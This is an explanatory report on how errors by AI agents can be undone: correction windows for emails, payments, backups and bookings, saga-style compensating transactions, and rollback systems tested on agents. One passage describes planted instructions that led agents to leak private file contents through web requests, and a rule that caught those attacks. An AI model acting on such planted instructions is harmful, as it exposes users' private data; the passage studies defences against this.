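Users correct agents far more often after a turn than during it. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they let it finish and then pushed back by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Waiting until the turn ends is often good enough for code, because developers can discard a bad change before they adopt it. It would be risky with an agent that sends messages or makes payments, because other people may already have acted on them by then.

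Neither figure is a rate of detected errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, and only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Developers can also push back over matters of style. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to identify pushback. Their volunteers are early adopters, who may watch their agents more closely than most people do.

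The sources differ on how often the agent itself stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, it asked in only about 3% of turns. Differences between users and tasks could explain the gap. A question helps only if the agent asks it before the mistaken action.

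Users can only object to errors they see. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code before and after developers saved each set of changes to their projects. Where an agent had written more than 99% of the code, the changes introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 added lines and removed 0.08, or about six new flaws for every one removed. Where people had written all the code, the figures were 0.12 and 0.04. A scanner can raise false alarms, and not every flaw leads to harm. Still, the results suggest that security errors can outlast the session in which an agent made them, even when its user is quick to complain about visible problems.

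These figures come from people who return to the agent with another prompt. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. An agent that runs on a schedule may have no user waiting for its answer, so a median turn of under a minute is weak evidence of how long its errors stand.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About half the actions were in software engineering. Claude classified 73% of the actions as involving a person in some way and 0.8%, about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks and 87% on the simplest ones. Claude had limited information about each system and classified each action separately, so it could miss a later human review and could not assess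 the combined effect of a series of actions.

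## Which actions can be repaired afterwards?

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible leaves open how hard the other 99.2% would be to repair. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, which they number R0 to R4:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Reading a database | Act |
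| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Saving a set of code changes | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No step can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending content to outsiders | Never act on its own |

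A person can still authorise an R4 action. If an action has several effects, the least recoverable one determines its class, and an action that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

R1 is narrow because it requires all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, permission to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A log of every change could meet the first condition even if nobody available has that permission.

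The information needed to reverse an action usually has to be saved before the agent acts, since many actions destroy it. *CoAgent* (2026), which proposes a way for several agents to work on the same system, therefore builds each tool in three parts. The first saves what a reversal would need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the old state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies its structure and all its rows. The method does not work for payments or email to outsiders, which have no reverse step.

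Other schemes have fewer classes. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has two, and treats an effect as irreversible if the agent's own system cannot restore the earlier state on its own. That test puts a card payment that the shop would refund in the same class as a leaked secret. Two classes may be enough to decide when an agent must ask before acting, but they don't show whether a quick response would still help. Middle classes help show this by separating out the errors that people can still partly repair.

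### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They had help from AI in drafting the labels:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
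| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in the irreversible class. Anthropic's much lower figure is compatible with this because Anthropic counted actions, not tools, and agents may use harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones. A tool's label also reflects the worst it can do. For example, a tool that runs any database command can delete records, even if an agent mostly uses it for small updates.

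Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels; 67 were higher and six were lower. This is weak evidence about how well independent reviewers would agree, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them.

The disagreement was mostly about the middle classes. Sufi's ratings matched 58 of the 68 draft labels at the two ends of the scale, but only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the draft, Sufi kept one in that class. Some differences came from assumptions about who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might already have seen the change. Both vary between workplaces, so a tool's label cannot account for them.

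### When a repair does new damage

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery methods work when somebody has used the affected file or database since the error. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file after the researchers had saved a copy. In some trials, a simulated colleague then changed a different paragraph or the same line. The researchers tried three repairs:

- Restoring the whole saved file removed the agent's edit, but also erased the colleague's work in all eight trials with a later edit.
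- Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since protected the colleague's work in all eight, but left the agent's edit in place.
- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in the four trials where they had changed different paragraphs. In the four where both had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out.

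Restoring an old copy of a file becomes more dangerous with time. Suppose colleagues edit a shared file at random, on average once per eight-hour working day. The chance that restoring the old copy after t working days erases somebody's work is 1 − e^(−t), which is about 12% after an hour, 63% after a day and 95% after three days. The safer methods avoid this damage, but they more often need a person to finish the repair as later edits accumulate.

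The researchers found similar problems in Git, a program that saves developers' work as a series of commits. The documented way to undo an agent's commit is to step back one commit, which worked in ordinary cases. But when a developer was partway through merging two lines of work, stepping back restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, stepping back removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

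A repair can also pass an obvious check and still lose data. In a database experiment, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. A proper check must therefore confirm that the error is gone and that other people's later work is still there.

These were small tests on invented data, with two to four versions of each case, and nobody edited anything while a repair was running. They show that common undo methods can fail in these ways, but not how often.

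The same action can have different correction windows in different software. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Restarting Chromium or Firefox instead of reopening the tab lost the text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes deriving a reversibility score for a whole task from the agent's tools before the task begins. The Git and browser results count against relying on such a score, because what a user could recover depended on the state of the project or on the browser.

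Late repairs can do financial damage too. The payment company Stripe warns in *Refund and cancel payments* that if a business refunds a bank debit while the customer's bank is already disputing the charge, the customer may receive the money twice. The longer the business waits, the more likely the customer is to have gone to the bank. The business may then have little time to take its refund back. According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, some card refunds can be cancelled for a short time, after which the business has to charge the customer again.

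### Ten actions and their windows

The fixed periods in the table below come from Google's *Check activity & file versions* and *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), Amazon Web Services' *Backup retention period*, Stripe's refund rules, the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) and the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement*. Public posts, leaked passwords, access changes and physical acts have no set period.

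| Action | What restores it | What only compensates | Who must cooperate | When the window for restoration closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | A saved earlier version | Rewriting the lost text | Anyone who has edited the file since | In Google Drive, possibly after 30 days or 100 newer versions |
| Database deletion | A backup | Rebuilding records from receipts and emails | The hosting company, if it holds the backup | On AWS, after up to 35 days, depending on the customer's settings |
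| Email | Cancelling it before delivery, or recalling it unread | A correction or apology | For a recall, the recipient's organisation | In Gmail, after 5 to 30 seconds; in Microsoft's system, after 365 days by default or once somebody reads it |
| Public post | Deleting it before anyone sees it | A correction | The website, and readers who have copied it | When the first outsider sees it |
| Leaked password | Replacing it before anyone uses it | Repairing what an intruder did | The service that accepts the password | When somebody misuses it |
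| Card payment | Cancelling or reversing it | A later refund | The business that took the payment | Shortly after the charge |
| Bank wire | Cancelling the order | Recovering the money from the recipient | The sender's bank, then the recipient's bank | Usually when the bank accepts the order |
| Access change | Changing the permission back | Making up for lost work or exposed data | An administrator | When somebody uses the wrong access or needs the missing access |
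| Flight booking | Cancelling without a penalty | A partial refund or a credit | The airline | In the US, often 24 hours after booking |
| Physical act, such as sending out a technician | Calling it off before it starts | Paying for the wasted visit | The person carrying it out | When the act begins |

The correction window for a database depends on how someone created it. AWS keeps backups for seven days by default if they used its website, but for only one day if they used a program or typed commands, as an agent normally would. With the one-day default, an error on Friday evening could be beyond repair by Monday morning. Whoever deletes a database also chooses whether to keep its automatic backups, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*, so an agent could mistakenly delete a database and its backups with the same command.

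When the backups do exist, AWS restores them without erasing later work. AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS* describes how the service builds a new database from the backup and leaves the current one untouched. Somebody still has to combine the two. AWS saves the log of changes every five minutes, so a restore may miss the last few minutes before an error.

Microsoft's 365-day window for recalling email offers less protection than its length suggests. Office 365 IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) points out that even a successful recall doesn't guarantee that the recipient hasn't already read or printed the message. Until recently, recall also worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced its extension to other organisations that use the same system,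 but the recipient's organisation must first turn the feature on and add the sender's organisation to a list. An agent that emails the wrong client therefore usually has only seconds, if any time at all, to take the message back.

Undoing a card payment gets harder in stages. Stripe lets a business cancel a payment without a fee before it is complete. A refund soon afterwards may work as a reversal, which removes the original charge from the customer's statement. With a later refund, the charge stays on the statement, the refund takes about 5 to 10 business days to appear, and Stripe keeps its processing fee.

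Bank wires follow stricter rules. Under New York's law, the sender can cancel if the bank receives notice in time to act before accepting the order. After that, the sender can cancel only if the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the law permits cancellation only if the payment was unauthorised or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid the wrong party or paid too much. On Fedwire, the US central bank's transfer system, acceptance can come quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Transfer System* says that a payment is final once the receiving bank has been credited or sent the payment order. Consumer-protection law adds separate rights for some payments.

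The flight rule has two limits that an agent could easily miss. It applies only to bookings made at least a week before departure, according to the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations. It also lets an airline choose between free cancellation and holding the fare for 24 hours without payment. If the airline offers only the hold, an agent that pays immediately may lose the chance to back out for free.

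### Repair for the user and for other people

A repair can fix an error for the user and still leave someone else worse off. Suppose an agent shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company. Withdrawing access solves the user's problem, since the file is unchanged, but it doesn't help the employees whose colleagues have already seen their salaries.

The repair may also burden people who did nothing wrong. When Microsoft's system recalls an email, it deletes the message from the recipient's mailbox. Microsoft found that people who had already read a message could be puzzled when it vanished, so it added a notice, which is off by default. The recipient of a bank wire may have to return money they thought was theirs. Under New York's law, if the bank agrees to try to cancel a wire, the sender must cover the bank's resulting losses and expenses, including legal fees, even if the attempt fails.

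People disagree about what a good repair looks like. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for repairing harm done by a computer-using agent. Raters tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough. But when two people judged the same pair, as happened for 130 of the pairs, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

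Li and colleagues say the figure is low because the best recovery depends on whose interests come first. That is plausible, but raters would also disagree if two plans were similar in quality or if they rated carelessly. The raters judged invented situations in which they had nothing to lose. One of the study's eight criteria is whether a plan respects the user's choices, but none specifically covers whether other affected people had a say. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to choose repairs that suit its user but harm other people.

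### How reversible steps add up to an irreversible result

An agent can take steps that each seem reversible and still cause damage that nobody can undo. Suppose it has to load a large amount of data into an AWS database. It turns off automatic backups to speed up the work, loads the data over the existing records, and turns backups on again. The backup setting is easy to change back, and restoring a backup would normally undo a bad load. But AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* (2025) warns that turning automatic backups off deletes all the existing ones. If the agent loaded the wrong data, the old records are gone unless somebody kept a separate copy.

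Two steps that each change nothing can also disclose private data when combined. Reading a private file has no outside effect, and neither, normally, does fetching a web page. But a page request can carry text to whoever runs the website, so an agent that does both may give away the file's contents. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule under which an agent that has read any data must ask before taking an action that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

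They applied the rule to records of 2,158 earlier runs by agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where it would have made the agent ask. In 949 of the runs, somebody had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a specific action:

| Policy | Attack actions paused | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
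| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's rule | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The rule caught 11 more attacks than the simpler policy of asking before every change, with only nine extra requests for approval. All 11 depended on treating a web request as a possible leak. When the researchers treated it as ordinary reading, the rule caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simpler policy. The rule also did not reduce the number of approval requests, which came to about 1.6 per ordinary run. The study used old records, so it cannot show whether a person would have refused the dangerous actions.

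Timing can make a series of steps irreversible even when none of them affects the others. If step i happens at time tᵢ and its correction window lasts wᵢ, a user can undo the whole series only until the earliest of the times tᵢ + wᵢ. Suppose an agent books a flight at 9:00 on Monday with 24 hours of free cancellation, and a hotel at 10:00 on Tuesday with 48 hours. The flight's window closes an hour before the agent books the hotel, so there is no time when the traveller can cancel both for free, even though each booking was free to cancel when the agent made it.

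*Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the related point that an irreversible step early in a task limits which corrections remain possible later. In the travel example, the flight booking becomes irreversible simply because time passes. If the agent had booked the hotel at 10:00 on Monday instead, the traveller would have had 23 hours to cancel both.

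## How do sagas undo steps that have already been completed?

An AI agent may book a trip as a single task, but the airline and the hotel complete their bookings separately, and no single command cancels both. Database engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, and one of their solutions was the saga, a long task split into steps that are completed separately. Each step is paired with a compensating transaction, an operation written in advance to offset the step after it has been completed. Developers have since adapted sagas for AI agents, but an ordinary online shop is a simpler example.

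### Ordinary transactions

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. Suppose a bank moves $50 from a customer's savings account to their current account. If the computer crashes after taking the money out of savings but before adding it to the current account, the database reverses the withdrawal. Nobody else can see either change until both are finished and the database commits the transaction, which makes them permanent.

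*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where people can negotiate freely but are bound once they sign. Before the commit, an error is easy to correct because nobody has relied on the new values. Afterwards, only another transaction can change the result. For example, an employer that has underpaid somebody pays the difference. Similarly, accountants leave a wrong entry in the books and add a second one to correct it.

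A database can never undo certain actions. Gray calls these "real" actions and gives the example of a machine dispensing cash. Databases delay these actions until the transaction commits, so a failed transaction never triggers them.

Transactions work well for tasks that take a fraction of a second. To hide unfinished changes, a database typically locks the records involved, and anyone else who needs them has to wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) points out that long transactions can therefore significantly delay the shorter and more common ones. If an order took three hours to complete and locked a shop's stock record for a coat, nobody else could buy that coat for three hours.

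The database could instead let other transactions use the unfinished changes, but this makes the changes harder to undo. If a transaction fails after a second one has used its results, the database must also cancel the second, then any others that relied on the second. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), Korth, Levy and Silberschatz warn that these "cascading aborts" can spread uncontrollably.

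Work that crosses organisations is harder still, because each organisation has its own database. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks all the participants to prepare their changes and, if they are all ready, tells them to commit. Each participant must keep its records locked until it hears the decision, so if the coordinator fails, they can all be left waiting. A bank, for example, is unlikely to keep a customer's account locked while a shop looks for a courier.

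### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed breaking the long transaction into steps, T₁ to Tₙ. Each step is an ordinary transaction that commits as soon as it is finished, so other people can use the records between steps. A compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on, can offset each completed step. The system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step succeeds:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

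or the saga stops after some step Tₖ, and the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, wrote the saga model in formal logic and proved that a saga following its rules always either completes every step or runs compensating transactions for its completed steps in reverse order. If a step fails partway through, the database erases that step's unfinished changes as usual, so only the completed steps need compensating transactions. The order is reversed because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a saga that opened an account and paid money into it must take the money out before closing the account.

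In the original design, the last step has no compensating transaction, because the saga has succeeded once that step commits. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (2019) applies the same reasoning to earlier steps. Its example saga creates an order, reserves part of the customer's credit and approves the order. The approval cannot fail, so the credit reservation needs no compensating transaction either.

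Undoing the completed steps is called backward recovery. The alternative, forward recovery, is to retry the failed step and carry on. This requires a save point, a record of the saga's progress from which the system can resume. A system can also combine the two. If it recorded a save point after T₂ and crashed during T₄, it could run C₃ to return to the save point and then run T₃ and T₄ again.

Forward recovery suits temporary problems, such as a courier's website being down for a minute. It doesn't help if the courier won't deliver to the customer's country. Microsoft's *compensating transaction* recommends retrying first, and starting to undo the work only if the step keeps failing or cannot recover.

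### What it costs to cancel an order

Suppose an online shop sells a coat for $120 and handles each order as a saga with four steps. The costs are invented:

| Step | Compensating transaction | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: charge the card $120 | C₁: refund $120 | $4 card fee, which the shop does not get back |
| T₂: reserve the coat | C₂: release it for sale | Nothing |
| T₃: ship the parcel | C₃: have the customer return it | $36 |
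| T₄: email the customer | None, as this is the last step | – |

The $36 consists of $9 for the wasted delivery, $9 for return postage, and $18 for inspecting the coat and selling it at a lower price.

Suppose the order is an accidental duplicate. If the shop finds out after reserving the coat but before shipping it, it runs C₂ and C₁ and loses $4. If it finds out after shipping, it also needs C₃, and the total loss rises to $40, provided the customer returns the coat. If the customer never returns it and the coat cost the shop $70, the shop loses $70 + $9 + $4 = $83.

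Undoing everything is sometimes the wrong response. In the original saga model, one failed step cancels the whole saga, so if the email in T₄ fails, the shop has to recall the parcel and refund the customer, at a cost of $40. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham describe a variation in which some steps are not "vital", so the saga can succeed without them. They also allow substitute steps, such as using a second courier if the first refuses the parcel.

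The more common approach is to choose a point of no return, which Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the pivot. If a step fails before the pivot, the saga undoes the steps it has completed. After the pivot, the saga can only go forward, so every remaining step must be one the system can repeat until it works. In this example the pivot is shipping, so if the email fails, the shop sends it again.

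A pivot isn't always impossible to undo. The shop could get the coat back, but it treats shipping as final because a return is slow and expensive. A jeweller who had sent a $10,000 watch to the wrong address would probably try to get it back.

Steps that are hard to undo belong near the end of a saga, because fewer things can then go wrong after them. Microsoft recommends completing all critical checks before any irreversible step. If 10 in every 1,000 orders are duplicates, checking for them after shipping costs the shop $40 per duplicate, or $400 per 1,000 orders. Checking between the reservation and shipping costs $40 per 1,000 orders, and checking before the charge costs nothing.

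The order of the easier steps matters too. Suppose steps A and B can go in either order and rarely fail. If A goes first, the shop has to undo it whenever B fails, so the average cost is about p_B × c_A, where p_B is the chance that B fails and c_A is the cost of undoing A. If B goes first, the average cost is about p_A × c_B. In the example, the shop charges the card before it reserves the coat. If the coat is sold out for 5% of orders, the shop loses 0.05 × $4 = $0.20 per order on refunds, or $200 per 1,000 orders. The shop should reserve the coat first, because releasing it if the bank declines the card costs nothing.

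### What sagas give up

A saga's steps take effect one at a time, so other people can see and act on a partly finished task. While the duplicate order reserves the last coat, another customer may see that it is sold out and buy one elsewhere, and releasing the coat does not bring that customer back.

Undoing a step can also erase changes made since. Suppose a shop has ten coats. The saga reserves one, leaving nine, and then somebody else buys one, leaving eight. If the compensating transaction restores the old figure of ten, it wipes out the second sale, and the shop lists a coat it doesn't have. If it adds one to the current figure instead, the count is nine, which is correct. Microsoft recommends this kind of update, which gives the same result whatever order the changes happen in. It avoids the damage that Waghmare and Sufi found when they restored old copies of files that colleagues had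 since edited.

A compensating transaction also doesn't recreate the exact past. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer returning goods. The original sale may have led the shop to order more stock from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. When the goods come back, somebody has to decide whether to cancel the supplier order, keep the customer on the list, and give a refund or store credit. These decisions depend on the shop's policies, so they can't be derived from database theory.

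Korth and colleagues compare the result of a compensating transaction with what would have happened if the original transaction had never taken place, which is the same comparison that defines restoration. They find that a compensating transaction guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would have existed without the original transaction. The shop's records can be consistent even though it has a coat on order that it no longer needs. Some traces remain by design. According to arc42's *saga pattern*, audit records survive, and so does anything that others have already seen.

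Finally, a compensating transaction can fail. A customer may have closed the card account that the refund was meant for. Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun, since cancelling a cancellation makes no sense. Engineers at the computer company Oxide likewise have a rule that a saga's undo actions must never fail. Programmers can follow this rule for changes in their own database, but they cannot make a bank accept a refund.

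Long sagas make such failures more likely. If undoing a task takes five compensating transactions and each works 99% of the time, at least one will fail in about 5% of cases (1 − 0.99⁵). Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, an older version of its guide, recommends that the system resume from the point of failure and, if that doesn't work, alert a person with as much detail as possible about what went wrong. The repair delay then depends on how soon somebody deals with the alert.

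### Repeating requests safely

Sometimes a system cannot tell whether a step has failed. milanjovanovic.tech's *Saga Pattern in .NET* describes a payment request that times out, although the payment may have gone through. If the shop sends the request again, it may charge the customer $240 for a $120 coat. If it gives up, the customer may have paid for a coat that the shop never sends.

So that retries are safe, developers usually make requests idempotent, which means that repeating one has no further effect. Marking an order as cancelled is naturally idempotent, because a cancelled order stays cancelled if it is marked again. Repeating a card charge could take the money twice, so the shop attaches a unique reference to the request. If the payment company receives the same reference again, it returns the first result instead of charging the card again. Refunds need the same protection, or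 the shop could lose another $120 by retrying one.

Requests can also arrive out of sequence. If the shop's original charge is stuck in the network, the cancellation may reach the payment company first, and the charge may then go through on an order that no longer exists. Oxide's rules require that if an action runs again after its undo action, the result must be the same as if the undo action had come last. The payment company therefore has to keep a record of the cancellation and refuse the late charge.

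### Provisional records and reservations

Other programs can see a saga's unfinished work, but the saga can label it as unfinished. In the example in *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas*, each order is created as "pending" and later changed to "approved". This kind of label is called a semantic lock. In the coat example, the warehouse could see the label and wait to pack the order, and the purchasing department could wait to order a replacement. The lock only works if every program that reads the record checks the label and handles it correctly. If they all wait for the label to change, the shop will have the same delays that sagas were meant to avoid.

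In a reserve-then-confirm protocol, the first request reserves something and a second either takes or releases it. leanstudy's *System Design Fundamentals*, a study guide for programmers, gives the example of reserving stock without deducting it from the total. Card payments can work the same way. The shop asks the bank to set aside $120 and collects the money only when it is ready to ship the coat. If the shop cancels before then, there is no payment to refund. If the payment company doesn't charge for such cancellations, undoing the duplicate order before shipping costs nothing instead of $4.

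The shop could also add an hour's hold between reserving and confirming. A customer who noticed the duplicate within the hour could cancel it before any money moved, but nobody else could buy the coat in the meantime. Reservations therefore usually expire after a set time, which also frees the coat if the shop's system crashes. If the confirmation arrives after that, somebody else may already have bought the coat.

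### When every step reports success

A saga starts to undo its work when a step reports failure. But suppose the shop doesn't check for duplicate orders and receives the same order twice. For the second order, it charges the card, reserves the coat, ships it and sends the email, and every step succeeds. The customer finds out five days later, when a second coat arrives. No step has failed, so the saga never runs its compensating transactions.

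Gray's plan for reliable computers relies on "fail-fast" parts, which either work correctly or detect that they have failed and stop. Sagas rely on their steps in much the same way. Each step in the duplicate order worked correctly by this standard because it carried out the shop system's request, but the request itself was mistaken.

In 1990, Korth and colleagues described a transaction as "committed erroneously" if the system detected nothing wrong but people later discovered an outside reason why it should not have gone ahead. A compensating transaction can still offset the error, but somebody has to notice the error and decide to run the transaction.

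By then, the system may no longer be able to undo the task. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham note that in the original model nobody can cancel a saga after its last step commits, and that the system then removes the information its compensating transactions would need. They propose a variation in which the last step has its own compensating transaction, so the saga can still be undone after all its steps are complete. Designers would then have to decide how long to keep each saga's information. If the shop deleted it after three days, a customer who noticed the duplicate on the fifth day would be too late.

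A saga may lack compensating transactions for some of its steps. In the saga that reserves credit and then approves an order, the programmer can leave out the operation that releases the credit, because the approval never fails. If someone later discovers that the approved order was fraudulent, the saga has no built-in way to release the credit.

The effects will also have spread further. Gray describes a design by Davies and Bjork that recorded which transactions had relied on which values, so that a correction could reach every result based on an error. The record-keeping and the poor performance they expected put off most people who looked at it, and Wood later showed that this dependency information grows exponentially. Without such a record, the shop's staff would have to work out which supplier orders and sales forecasts had counted the second coat.

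## How well does rollback work for AI agents?

Rollback means returning a task to an earlier point and undoing what has happened since. In tests, it helps AI agents recover from many errors found while the agents are still working, provided they can restore everything they changed. There is much less evidence about errors that a person finds after the task is over.

Sagas are designed for steps that a programmer knows in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so there may be no plan for undoing the combination it ends up with. When it retries a failed step, it may also reword an email or split a payment in two. The retry then looks like a new request, and the reference that normally prevents duplicates may not match. An agent's mistaken action also often completes successfully, as the shop's duplicate order did, so nothing triggers a rollback.

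### Letting a language model plan the undo steps

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plans both the task and the compensating transactions that would undo it. In its main example, a traveller approves an itinerary from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The system then creates one agent to make each booking and another to cancel it, and records which bookings depend on which. If the flight falls through, the system uses this record to find the other bookings it must cancel, and cancels them in reverse order. Because language models are unreliable at checking their own work, a separate validation agent checks the undo plan beforehand and each booking as it is made.

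The experiments involved no real bookings. Chang and Geng tried four scheduling problems in March 2025, with models that are now old, and described the results case by case instead of measuring a success rate. In one problem, friends had to run errands and reach a wedding venue by 3 p.m. At 1 p.m. an accident tripled travel times around the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan that had the driver set off for the airport just after 1 p.m., although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40.

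The same confusion would be dangerous in an undo plan. An agent that misremembers what it has done could try to cancel a booking it never made, or overlook one it did make. SagaLLM sensibly guards against this by keeping a log of completed actions that later planning cannot change. It is less clear how much the rest of the system adds. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also print a schedule from OpenAI's o1 model that gets everyone to the venue by 2:40. They leave formal verification of the generated undo code to future work, so the study doesn't show how often such code would work.

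### When a confirmation gets lost

Sometimes a step succeeds but the agent doesn't find out. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice under the same settings. One run was normal. In the other, a service made the requested change, but the agent received an error instead of a confirmation.

Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the error in 43% of cases by simply retrying. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the normal runs but recovered in only 21% of cases by retrying. In 58% of their trials with simple retries, they duplicated an effect, for example by charging a customer twice.

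Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. For four of the tasks, the researchers could also interrupt a change halfway through. The table shows how often the commercial models recovered on those four:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a reference on each request | 77% | 0% | 46% |
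| Check what happened, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If an action is interrupted before it changes anything, retrying it is harmless. If it is interrupted after the change is made, checking before retrying prevents many duplicates. When the interruption came partway through, checking helped in only one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and move on to the next step. In another task, an interrupted Git operation had left behind a lock file that blocked the retry, and finding such a problem is of little use if the agent has no way to clean it up.

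Changing the services produced the largest improvement. Across all 12 tasks in the main test, attaching a reference to each request raised the commercial models' recovery after a lost confirmation from 21% to just 33%, because only some services recognised repeated references. When every service recognised them, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared.

The test's software calculated each reference from the task and the exact contents of the request, so a reworded request would get a new reference and could still cause a duplicate. A user who wanted two identical gift cards might get only one, because the second order would look like a repeat of the first. The test used 12 tasks, imitation services and one fault per run, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what would happen elsewhere.

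### Holding effects back

An agent can avoid some repairs by delaying the actions it could not undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that separates running a tool from making its effects final. It treats actions differently according to their class:

- Reversible actions, such as reserving a hotel room, run immediately. If the task fails, Atomix cancels them.
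- Actions that can wait, such as writing a local file, run only when the task is ready to commit.
- Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, also wait. The agent receives a message that the email is in a queue, and carries on with its work.

The software running the agent signals when a group of steps is complete. Atomix then makes their effects final once all earlier work on the same records has finished. If one agent cancels an order while another is preparing to change its delivery address, Atomix makes the second agent start again from the order's cancelled state, so it doesn't save a change based on old information.

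Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on customer service tasks for an online shop, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. A task counted as a clean success only if the result was correct and the agent left no duplicates or half-finished changes. With faults in 30% of tool calls, the clean success rate was 57% for Atomix and 0 to 7% for six of the seven alternatives, including one based on sagas.

The seventh alternative, checkpoint replay, restores the agent's saved state and repeats the work from there. It completed 53% of tasks, a difference of one task out of 30 from Atomix. The 30% fault rate was a deliberate stress test, and Atomix's advantage depends on the pattern of faults. In a milder test where the faults came in bursts, Atomix completed 67% of tasks and an agent with no transaction system completed 60%.

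Atomix had a clearer advantage over checkpoint replay in a test with emails. In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email and something then happened that should have stopped it, such as a later step failing:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two other methods that hold emails back | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with the email action in the wrong class | 300 |

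Every method still sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Sagas did badly because they send the email first and cannot take it back. The two other methods matched Atomix, but developers had to write more code for each tool.

The last row is the main practical concern. Atomix depends on developers to classify each action correctly, and the draft labels that Sufi reviewed often made recovery look too easy. Such an error could lead Atomix to run an irreversible action immediately.

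Atomix's queue holds the email too briefly for anyone to review it. In a test that combined several kinds of problem, the average wait was about 0.1 milliseconds. Before releasing an email, Atomix checks whether the steps are complete and in a safe order, so an email to the wrong client would go out if every step had reported success. Atomix doesn't supply a check of the content, though developers can add their own. Once it commits a task, it treats all the effects as final, including hotel reservations that it could have cancelled a moment earlier.

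A hold also cannot guarantee that a set of irreversible actions will either all happen or all be called off. If an agent makes a bank transfer and emails the recipient, the transfer may go through and the email then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only the outside services could prevent this, by committing both actions together.

### Changing the instructions partway through

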